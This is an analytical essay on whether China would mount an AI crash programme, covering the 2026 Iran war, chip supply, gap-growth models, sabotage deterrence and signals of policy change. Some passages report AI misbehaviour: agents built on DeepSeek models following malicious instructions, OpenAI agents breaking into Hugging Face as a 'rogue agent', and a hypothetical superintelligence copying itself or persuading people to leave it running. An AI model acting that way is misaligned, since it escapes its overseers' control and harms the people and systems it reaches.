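The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gave Chinese officers a case to study. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces after 38 days.

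Chinese military writers responded to the Iran war within weeks. On 23 April, *PLA Daily* called it a turning point, saying that for the first time an army had used AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results. Liu (2026), in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reports that the commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster in early warning, command, logistics and drone swarms, and recommended "anti-AI" methods for disrupting an opponent's kill chain.

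Other writers focused more on what had made the software useful. Kuang Lasheng, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued that Americans had spent years gathering intelligence, studying daily routines and rehearsing. Kuang warned that even a powerful algorithm is of little value with outdated information. Critics of the American campaign blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors that harmed civilians. One strike, on a primary school in Minab, killed more than 170 people.

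Two of Kuang's colleagues, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, pointed to Iran's cheap drones, which used up American interceptors that cost far more. Analysts at a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security reasoned that the more armies rely on AI to find targets, the more the data centres that run it become targets themselves. That could affect where Beijing would put a large AI project and how well it would defend the site.

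Breaking Defense concludes that the war mostly reinforced what these writers already believed, and that their articles don't prove any change in doctrine or procurement. AI wasn't everyone's main lesson. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, finds that Chinese analysts were impressed by weaknesses in American leadership, military capabilities and alliances. The consultancy Wikistrat surveyed ten specialists on China and its military in early April, and nearly all said the war had not made a Chinese move on Taiwan more likely.

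Faster targeting also did not win the war. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. A Chinese general could draw the same lesson and ask for more drones, more ammunition and better data rather than a smarter model.

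The war suggests that not every impressive military use of AI would push Beijing into an emergency. It is weaker evidence about how Beijing would react to a sudden leap in capability, because Maven helped people do familiar work faster and did not give the United States a weapon that Iran couldn't understand. Chinese officers were also observing the war, not fighting it. It seemed to confirm that their plans were sound, whereas the 1991 Gulf War led to reform because it convinced them that their forces were obsolete.

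### Why the armed forces might hold back

The PLA serves the Communist Party, and at the July study session Xi demanded the party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. An AI system that gives orders nobody can explain would be hard to reconcile with that control. But AI could also let headquarters supervise officers it doesn't trust. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses advanced AI to make up for the weaknesses it sees in its commanders. The party's wish for control could therefore speed up some military uses of AI and slow others.

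Officials also say they distrust autonomous weapons. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that people must control all such systems to prevent "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he had an obvious reason to sound responsible. Warnings that officers address to one another are more convincing. Li and Ji write that as algorithms produce more of an army's assessments, a mistake does more damage, and does it as fast as the algorithm runs. They want human checks and a clear record of who is responsible.

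In 2022 two other Chinese writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but similar warnings were rare among the 140 articles in that study. Wang and colleagues likewise found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or accidental escalation. Chinese officers seem to worry more about AI performing badly than about losing control of capable AI.

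Purges have probably made officers more careful. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman. Corruption in buying weapons has been a recurring charge, and in July Xi asked for better supervision of major projects. Officers might therefore hesitate to propose a vast and risky AI programme, or to tell Xi that China had fallen behind. But if Xi himself became convinced that China needed such a programme, the purges would also have left fewer senior generals in a position to resist.

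The PLA also lacks good data. It hasn't fought a major war in nearly five decades, so it has few records of real combat for an AI to learn from. Wang and colleagues found PLA writers complaining of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. Security is another problem, because an enemy would try to deceive any military AI. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

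All this would slow the spread of AI through the armed forces, but not necessarily AI research. Xi could order a crash programme at a civilian lab while forbidding the army to use its results until they had passed years of tests. The lab and the army would compete mainly for chips. According to a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which draws on Bloomberg, at least seven university laboratories supporting the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

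### Would a threat to the nuclear deterrent be different?

China's nuclear deterrent works only if an American president believes that enough Chinese missiles would survive a first strike and get past American defences to make an attack unthinkable. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030.

AI could weaken China's ability to retaliate after an American nuclear strike by helping the United States find hidden launchers and submarines. Suppose China had 600 warheads ready for use and a first strike destroyed 90% of them. Sixty would survive, and if missile defences stopped 80% of those, 12 would reach their targets. If AI helped the strike destroy 97% instead, only 18 would survive and about four would get through. An increase of seven percentage points in the share destroyed would cut the retaliation by about two-thirds.

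The argument for treating this as different in kind from an economic lead is that a country that can no longer retaliate might have to give way in the next crisis over Taiwan, whereas one with less productive factories can import, copy and catch up over 20 years. Leaders who saw their country losing the ability to retaliate would also have reason to act before it was gone. Rong and Hu warn that AGI's offensive advantage could make striking first the best defence. They also doubt that AGI would be a stable deterrent, because nobody has enough experience to judge what an adversary's system can do, and it would be easy to overestimate it. Leaders might therefore react to a threat that didn't exist.

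There are good reasons to doubt the distinction. Even four nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for the United States, so a president would need extraordinary confidence in an untested system before risking a first strike. China also has relatively cheap countermeasures, as the Soviet Union did against Star Wars. It could build more launchers and decoys, or prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack, though the last would make accidental war more likely.

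Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two scholars in Shanghai, object to the nuclear comparison more broadly in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). They argue that it hides differences in how the two technologies work and affect security, and that thinking of AI as another Cold War leaves out every country except China and the United States. They write about how to govern AI, not whether missiles would survive an attack, but their argument is a reason not to assume that an AI breakthrough would have a single, unmistakable military effect, as the first atomic bomb did.

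An economic lead could also become a military one, or last much longer than usual. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, discuss two Chinese academics who feared that generative AI would divide the world into "haves and have-nots". If China's leaders shared that fear, they might act before their missiles were threatened.

A threat to China's nuclear deterrent would very probably get Xi's attention faster than falling behind in productivity. It's less clear that he would respond by speeding up AI. More launchers, quieter submarines and better decoys would protect China's missiles more directly, and the PLA already has experience requesting them. Xi would have a strong military reason to put AI research first only if his advisers told him that an American AI would keep finding ways around these measures faster than China could build new ones.

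## Whether China could speed up if it chose to

If Xi put AI research first, he could quickly change who used China's AI chips, but making many more of them would take years. Chinese labs might therefore be unable to speed up even if he ordered them to.

### Chips, spending and the lag

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 (reported in 정, 2026, *“中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존”...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*).

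Nearly half of this depends on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (24%) or use in China after they are smuggled in (22%). Nobody can count smuggled chips accurately. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal purchases add little. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington allowed sales in December 2025.

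Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's H100, and together they will provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year will equal 23 million H100s, five times all the AI computing power China is likely to have by December.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which Huawei chips were inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times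 as much computing power.

The spending gap is similar. Brookings counted $650 billion of AI spending announced for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which have since raised their plans. China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the target is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures usually are, it equals roughly ten million H100s, or less than half the computing power Nvidia will ship this year.

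Yet Chinese models are not far behind. In October, DeepSeek researchers privately put the lag at three to six months, according to a report in The Information that Parekh (2026) summarises in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. They thought it could reach nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure.

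Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leading labs while using a fraction of the leaders' computing power. They have done this partly through efficient methods and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation would stop working if an American lab gave no one outside the company access to its best model.

### What could change in months

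China could speed up fastest by pooling existing chips, as the fictional government in *AI 2027* does. About three-quarters of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents are inside China. If Beijing gave a fifth of the ones inside China to one project, that project would have about 700,000, more than eight times what Horinger has.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that many Chinese chips sat underused in small clusters. That spare capacity has probably shrunk. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A crash programme would now have to take most of its chips from companies that were using them.

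Training one enormous model is much harder on scattered chips, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Scattering matters less for automated research, much of which consists of running small, separate experiments and the agents that design them. A state project could spread that work over many sites, but it would still have to use a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

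Electricity would be China's smallest constraint if it chose to speed up. Yew and Wen (2026) describe a vast expansion of Chinese power generation in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips, and more of them, but it still has to obtain those chips.

Buying chips abroad could help China more than anything else on this list. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing could lift its own import limits in a day. But Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting sales to China, so Beijing would need both Nvidia and the American president to agree at a time when they would have the most reason to refuse.

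Renting is becoming harder too. In early November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they expected new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The US imposed the restrictions on 16 November, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need a licence to provide Chinese customers with more computing power than about 750 H100s supply. Existing suppliers have until February to get a licence or stop.

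Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely with Nvidia chips outside China, and it thinks that losing access to them would stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. But the rule is only weeks old, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier rules.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares two American policies. If Washington let Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers, the United States would have about seven times as much of it as China in 2027, and three to five times as much by 2030. If Washington enforced strict controls, the United States would have 12 times as much in 2027. By 2030 it could have five to 17 times as much, depending mainly on how many chips China could make. For the next year or two, then, Washington has more influence than Beijing over how much computing power a Chinese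 crash programme could use.

### What would take years

A large data centre takes about two years to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building started running in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. An emergency order might shorten construction, but the size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site that matched today's largest would be about a tenth the size of the largest one when it opened two years later.

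Factories are slower still. The immediate shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type of memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smugglers brought in. The stockpile should run out this year.

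DeepSeek's plans illustrate the chip shortage. Hart reports that the company wants 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is about half of this year's supply of that chip, and all 160,000 would provide only as much computing power as 80,000 Nvidia H100s.

Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, several times China's current total. China would still lack the advanced machines that print the smallest circuits, which Epoch AI doesn't expect it to produce until after 2030.

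A mobilisation that began today could therefore make a large difference if the contest lasted into the 2030s, but a much smaller one if AI research decided it within two years. This gives Beijing a reason to build factories whatever it believes about self-improvement. It also means the most useful preparations would have to start before leaders were sure they needed them.

### The cost of taking charge

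China's best AI companies have done well with little direction from the state. In early 2025 DeepSeek had no outside investors and relied on money from its parent, a hedge fund. State banks prefer mature technologies to risky research. Regulators have also delayed companies. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for new rules and a licence before it could offer its chatbot to the general public.

Merging the labs would remove some of what makes them productive. Several companies now try different designs, publish the results and borrow whatever works. A single project would have to choose among the designs early, and its managers would find it awkward to admit a bad choice. The best researchers might also leave. One at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were already thinking of giving up AI training because of the new American restrictions. More chips would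 probably persuade such researchers to stay, but moving them to a guarded campus might not.

Central direction could help when chips are scarce. The state could stop companies from bidding against one another and make them share the results of failed experiments. It could also have every lab work on Huawei's software, which improves as demanding users find its faults. Epoch AI thinks this process could narrow the gap with Nvidia faster than expected from the chips' specifications.

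Suppose extra chips made a lab's research 40% faster, but state management made its staff 25% less productive. The lab would end up only 5% faster (1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05). Nobody knows the true figures. Beijing could avoid much of the loss by leaving the companies separate and giving the most successful ones first claim on new chips, which would probably be more effective than nationalising them.

### How a seven-month gap grows

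Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind an American one, both are advancing at the same pace, and self-improvement then doubles the American lab's pace. Over the next year, the American lab makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, while the Chinese lab makes 12 months' worth. The gap grows by 12 months, to 19.

The result depends a good deal on what the Chinese lab does. In every row of this table, the American lab makes 24 months of progress.

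| What happens at the Chinese lab | Its progress in a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its foreign chips and works at half its old pace | 6 months | 25 months |
| It keeps its old pace | 12 months | 19 months |
| A crash programme makes it 50% faster | 18 months | 13 months |
| It starts its own loop after six months and doubles its pace | 18 months | 13 months |
| It starts its own loop at the same time as the American lab | 24 months | 7 months |
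| It copies everything the American lab does, three months later | 25 months | 6 months |

These gaps are measured in months of progress at the old pace, not calendar months. Because the American lab has been moving twice as fast, a 19-month gap means it passed the Chinese lab's current level only nine and a half calendar months earlier. Anyone who measured the lag by release dates would see it grow from seven months to nine and a half, which would look like an ordinary setback, even though the difference in ability had nearly tripled.

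Copying works best in this example, but it also depends most on the American lab, which has to publish its methods, sell its models or guard them badly. American companies have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts.

Open publication can speed up the leader as well as the follower. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which labs that share improvements can make progress self-sustaining together even if none could do so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two labs leads to another 0.7 of an improvement there and 0.4 at the other, which reads its papers. Within either lab alone, the gains would fade, since 0.7 is less than 1. Across both labs, each improvement would produce 1.1 more,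 so progress would sustain itself. In that case, American secrecy would slow both countries. But a lab whose own progress was already self-sustaining could stop publishing and keep accelerating.

Chinese companies are trying to build their own self-improvement loops. How far a late start would set them back depends on whether the acceleration continues. If self-improvement doubles each lab's pace only once, the gap grows by one month for every month of delay and then stops growing. If the American lab's pace instead doubles again every six months, and the Chinese lab goes through the same stages six months later, the gap would be 13 months of progress at the old pace after half a year, 25 after a year, and 49, or about four years, after a year and a half. The Chinese lab would still be only about six months behind by the calendar.

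The acceleration could also be brief. If the American lab's pace doubled for six months and then returned to normal, and the Chinese lab's did the same six months later, the gap would grow from seven months to 13 and then shrink back to seven. The model in *Recursive Criticality* allows for this, because research may get harder faster than AI gets better at it. In that model, more computing power speeds up progress but doesn't by itself make it self-sustaining, so extra chips alone would not determine whether the acceleration lasted.

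### If speed could not close the gap

If China could not catch up by working faster, it could still steal the leading American lab's model, which would close a 19-month gap in a day. But it would need enough chips to use the model. If the Chinese lab then advanced at one and a half times its old pace while the American lab advanced at twice the old pace, the Chinese lab would be six months behind again after a year. Theft therefore helps most when it can be repeated, but the first theft would lead the American lab to improve its security.

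Beijing could also try to bargain, and it would have slightly more to offer than its position suggests. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who want limits on the speed of AI development argue that the United States can afford to slow down only if China does too. A Chinese promise of restraint would be useful to these Americans if they could check it. Beijing can also threaten trade retaliation, and Rhodium Group thinks fear of that will help keep Washington from enforcing its controls fully. But a deal would be hard to time, because leaders in Beijing might not see the need for one early on, and later the Americans might be too far ahead to want one.

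The most dangerous choice would be to threaten the American project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that such threats could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. No country would try to dominate the world through AI, they argue, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, by means that could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

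Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has cause to fear the project whether it fails or succeeds, since the developers could lose control of their AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dictate terms to everyone else. They believe sabotage is easy enough that this kind of deterrence already exists. To make it stable, they want governments to agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces, partly by making chips at home.

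A follower might find sabotage tempting because delaying the leader also narrows the gap. If something stopped the American lab in the example for three months of the year, the lab would make 18 months of progress instead of 24, and the gap would be 13 months instead of 19. A crash programme that made China's own lab 50% faster would narrow the gap by the same amount.

But rapid AI self-improvement would be hard to deter because it would be hard to see. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, research inside a company might become self-sustaining before it looked unusually fast. Beijing might act too late, or attack a project that was never going to become self-sustaining.

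Sabotage also does less lasting damage than a nuclear weapon. The owners could repair the machines and restore the model from a copy, so an attacker would have to strike repeatedly to do more than delay them. Each attack on American soil would risk war between two nuclear powers. An American president might reasonably doubt that Beijing would run that risk to delay a research project, and in that case the threat would not deter Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that even a small chance of an attack would make a government more cautious. But that chance might also make the government hide its data centres, which would remove the openness their plan depends on.

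The threat would be greater for China than for the United States. An American lab far enough ahead to alarm Beijing would probably also have better AI for finding and repairing flaws in its own defences. China has fewer very large sites, and a crash programme that gathered its scarce chips on one campus would give the Americans an obvious target. Keeping the chips scattered would slow some research but make the programme much harder to stop.

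## What evidence would move Beijing, and how outsiders could tell

What would persuade China's leaders is a separate question from how outsiders could tell that they had been persuaded. An intercepted message from an American lab could convince Xi that AI was improving itself and leave no public trace. A travel ban on Chinese researchers would soon become public, but the reason for it might only be that a company was losing staff to its rivals.

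### An American claim, and a growing gap

If an American lab announced that its models now did all the research needed to build their successors, Chinese leaders would hear about it quickly. Cowhig shows that the Anthropic researchers' warnings of September 2026 reached Chinese readers two days after they appeared in the United States.

Believing the news is harder. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou 2026), a newsletter article on the American debate, describes all parties as "scrambling to manufacture risk narratives" for commercial and political advantage. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) reports that political analysts in Beijing explain American companies by looking at balance sheets and polls, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs about AI.

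The lab's announcement would be more convincing if the lab also stopped selling its best model and used the chips for its own research. Giving up that much revenue would be hard to dismiss as marketing. Impressive results would be less convincing. Chinese mathematicians can check an AI's proof without trusting the company that published it, but a strong model could produce the proof without being able to build its successor.

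If Beijing did believe the claim, it would have no such system of its own to shut down. The news would give it a reason to develop AI faster, unless the lab also admitted that it was losing control of its models. In that case, Beijing would have a reason to ask for talks.

A growing gap between American and Chinese models would be a different kind of evidence, because Chinese labs could measure it themselves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that China's leaders would be less relaxed about American AI being one or two years ahead if they expected superintelligence. A reply, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, calls their disbelief in superintelligence "an unstable parameter", because the party has often moved capital quickly, sometimes too much of it, when it saw a strategic opportunity.

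One bad year for Chinese AI would probably not change leaders' minds. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese labs could probably follow closely even if American labs reached superintelligence, noting that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A leader who agrees will expect any gap to close.

A lag that grew several times in a row would be harder to dismiss. Chinese labs might take five months to match one American model, seven to match the next and ten to match the one after that, despite using every method that had worked before. Beijing would also want its own testers to confirm the figures on problems that no lab had used in training. This evidence would strengthen the case for moving faster, but gathering it would take a year or two, and by then a self-improving lab could be far ahead.

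### A Chinese lab that repeats the result

A self-improvement loop in a Chinese lab would probably persuade Beijing more than anything that happened in an American lab, because officials could visit the lab, read its records and question its staff. They could also order a test, such as fixing the number of chips and letting the system improve its own training method three times. Gains of 10%, 12% and 15% would suggest that the loop was strengthening, while gains of 10%, 6% and 3% would suggest it was fading. A second lab could then repeat the test, in case the first lab's founder had exaggerated.

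Leaders would still have to hear about the result, and Qian found that Chinese labs can work on self-improvement without calling it that. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, the cyberspace regulator, whose registry had covered only models that could "shape public opinion", starts requiring companies to report every major update and give the state access to it. If real regulators did this, they would be much more likely to notice a self-improvement loop before a lab released a product.

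If a Chinese lab achieved a self-improvement loop, Beijing would want to give the lab more chips and guard it closely. It would have little reason to bargain away its new advantage unless the system did something alarming. Chinese officials would also find American claims more believable, since they would know that such a loop was possible. Mobilisation seems most likely if the American lead was growing at the same time, because leaders would then have proof that self-improvement worked and evidence that they were losing.

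### Demonstrations of what AI can do

Officials are more likely to believe in an attack when they can examine the damage. In early September Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, published a simulation of a major breach of WeChat, the app people in China use for much of daily life. Its researchers described how they could use AI tools in such an attack, which they called WeWorm. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since reduced the risk. In a Bloomberg column that Jewish World Review republished, Catherine Thorbecke argues that the demonstration still alarmed Beijing because one attack could combine the state security minister's top two dangers, social disorder and hacking.

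*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a larger example from early December, when American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and hacking. Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could resist quantum computers. Beijing has more reason to believe this warning than a single lab's boast, because the companies compete with one another and replacing encryption costs them money. Chinese officials can also watch whether American agencies change their own systems.

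But a successful attack can come from a strong model that isn't improving. Attacks would be evidence of self-improvement only if they kept getting better faster than defenders could respond. For instance, Chinese engineers might repair a flaw on Monday and find the system using a new method by Wednesday, week after week. Without such a pattern, Beijing would probably tighten its defences, replace vulnerable software and pay for better hacking models, as it began to do after Mythos.

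A military demonstration would give Beijing a stronger reason to move fast, especially if it affected China's nuclear forces, but it would also be easy to misread. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger, and both might enter a crisis expecting to win. Beijing would therefore need more than one surprising exercise to justify a crash programme. If American forces kept finding Chinese submarines after China had changed their routes, equipment and codes, Chinese officers would have ruled out most ordinary explanations.

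### An American state project

Chinese leaders would find an American government project easier to believe in than a private lab's breakthrough. Congress would have to fund it, and even a secret programme would need buildings, electricity and well-known researchers, who would suddenly stop publishing. The idea would also be familiar. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines how Chinese online media covered four American essays about superintelligence, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which calls for an AI Manhattan Project. The summaries were often serious and urgent, although many avoided discussing the rivalry between the two countries and the party's control over AI.

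Such a US project would give Beijing a strong reason to move faster, because it would combine a new capability with a clear intention to use it for national advantage. Beijing might respond even if nobody had yet built a self-improving system, so Washington could start a race with a project that later failed.

A state project could make bargaining easier in one respect, because a president who controlled the leading lab could promise to limit its work and then order it to comply. With several private companies, Beijing can't be sure that a promise from Washington would bind all of them. But even with a state project, Beijing would need a way to check that the lab was complying, which would be harder if the project were secret.

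### A serious accident

If an AI system escaped human control inside China, Beijing would probably try to stop it before thinking about a race. Lily Kuo suggests in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that it could shut the system down, black out the internet and detain those responsible. This might work on the AI agents of 2026, which still depend on computers that people can find and disconnect. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to expect this to work on a superintelligence, which could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

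After a successful shutdown, leaders might therefore wrongly conclude that their controls were sufficient and allow the research to continue. An accident that they failed to stop for several days, or that restarted from a hidden copy, would do much more to convince them that ordinary emergency measures were not enough.

Where an accident happens also matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, in an American accident with no Chinese victims, and the *Global Times* used it to promote Chinese AI. Its report, *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), emphasised that a Chinese model had helped investigators and quoted experts who called for openness and international cooperation.

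An accident with Chinese victims would be harder to treat this way, particularly if a Chinese model had caused it. Chinese developers already know that such an accident could happen. Thorbecke mentions a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

But if an accident happened in China, local officials or a frightened company might hide the worst details from Beijing as well as from the public. A comment in the forum discussion *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* quotes a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which warns that China censors information about accidents and has a record of managing crises badly.

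An accident would give Beijing its clearest reason to favour control, and it could lead to bargaining if both governments believed it might happen to them next. The new incident channel would help only if both sides used it. During the 2023 Chinese balloon crisis, Thorbecke recalls, the Pentagon tried to reach Chinese officers through a crisis line, but Beijing declined the call.

### Would it help to frighten Beijing?

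Some Americans want to alarm Beijing without waiting for an accident. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that "we need to make CHINA properly scared." He published the post in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a coordinated slowdown and the heads of rival companies were agreeing with him.

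The case for Smith's view starts from an argument that Thompson often hears in the United States. According to this argument, America should slow down before it builds an AI that nobody can control, but it can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. If China's leaders became afraid of the AI itself, they might want to slow down for their own safety, and the argument would no longer hold.

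Fear could also make them speed up. Zhang describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match or surpass this work within six months to a year. Liu reasons that stopping would not help because other companies would build the same AI anyway, which leaves "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu also fears what Anthropic would do with the most advanced AI, and compares that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

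Liu is one researcher, not a member of the Politburo, but Chinese media, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Liu feared AI but did not want restraint, because Liu feared an American company more. China's leaders could easily reason the same way.

American officials encourage the kind of fear that leads to racing. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" for the United States if it lost AI to China. A Chinese leader could use the same reasoning about losing to the United States to argue for mobilisation. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear specialists doubt it too. If Beijing shared those doubts, it could worry about accidents without fearing that restraint would mean defeat.

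Rendall and colleagues add that ignorance has some benefits. Leaders who treat superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control, but they are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

Smith is probably right that Beijing won't accept burdensome limits on AI unless it fears the technology. But the same evidence can make it fear either AI itself or falling behind. Readers of the Hugging Face incident may see agents that their makers could not control, or very good hackers that China doesn't have. Americans could reduce this problem by sharing detailed evidence of control failures and letting Chinese researchers reproduce them on Chinese models. Thorbecke similarly wants companies and researchers to exchange information directly. A warning that Chinese scientists had confirmed would look less like an American tactic, though it still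 might not outweigh the fear of falling behind.

### What would be hard to fake

To detect a change in Beijing's priorities, outsiders should give most weight to actions that would be expensive if those priorities had not changed. The table ranks six indicators by that cost, from highest to lowest.

| Indicator | Cost of faking it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to pool computing power | Very high, because companies lose customers and income | A chip shortage, or work on the national computing grid |
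| Large budget shifts | High, if other programmes really shrink | Officials relabel existing spending as AI |
| An end to open-weight releases | High, because China loses influence and cheap AI for its factories | Companies want to earn more from closed models |
| A central command body | Moderate, because ministries lose authority | A routine reorganisation |
| Secrecy and travel limits | Low, because they affect few people | Protection of trade secrets |
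| New Politburo wording | Almost none | Diplomacy, or a new slogan for old policies |

Pooling computing power is the best indicator because it takes chips away from other uses and closely affects the speed of AI development. An order that took busy chips from Alibaba and Tencent and gave them to one lab would be hard to explain unless Beijing had put that lab first, though a general order to share idle chips would mean little. Some evidence might appear outside China. In ChinaTalk's scenario of secret state use, rival companies also hand over computing power that they rent in South-East Asia, where foreign suppliers would notice that the same chips had a new user.

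Cuts to other programs would be better evidence of a change in Beijing's priorities than increases in AI spending, because a huge new AI fund could consist largely of money that local governments and state banks had already promised. If Beijing also postponed railways or reduced subsidies for electric cars, the fund would be more likely to represent a real change.

Ending open releases would hurt China's economic plans, which open models also serve. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that open models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI cheaply, and that this use produces real-world data. Xi would also have to reverse himself in public. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion of Xi's July speech in Shanghai, one speaker thought Xi became noticeably livelier when he turned to open source.

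A single lab's decision to stop releasing open models would be weak evidence that Beijing's priorities had changed, because some Chinese companies have already done this to make money. If every leading lab stopped in the same month, including those that had just promised another open model, a government order would be a much better explanation. Even then, the order might be meant to control AI rather than speed up its development, since Beijing could close dangerous models and then slow work on their successors.

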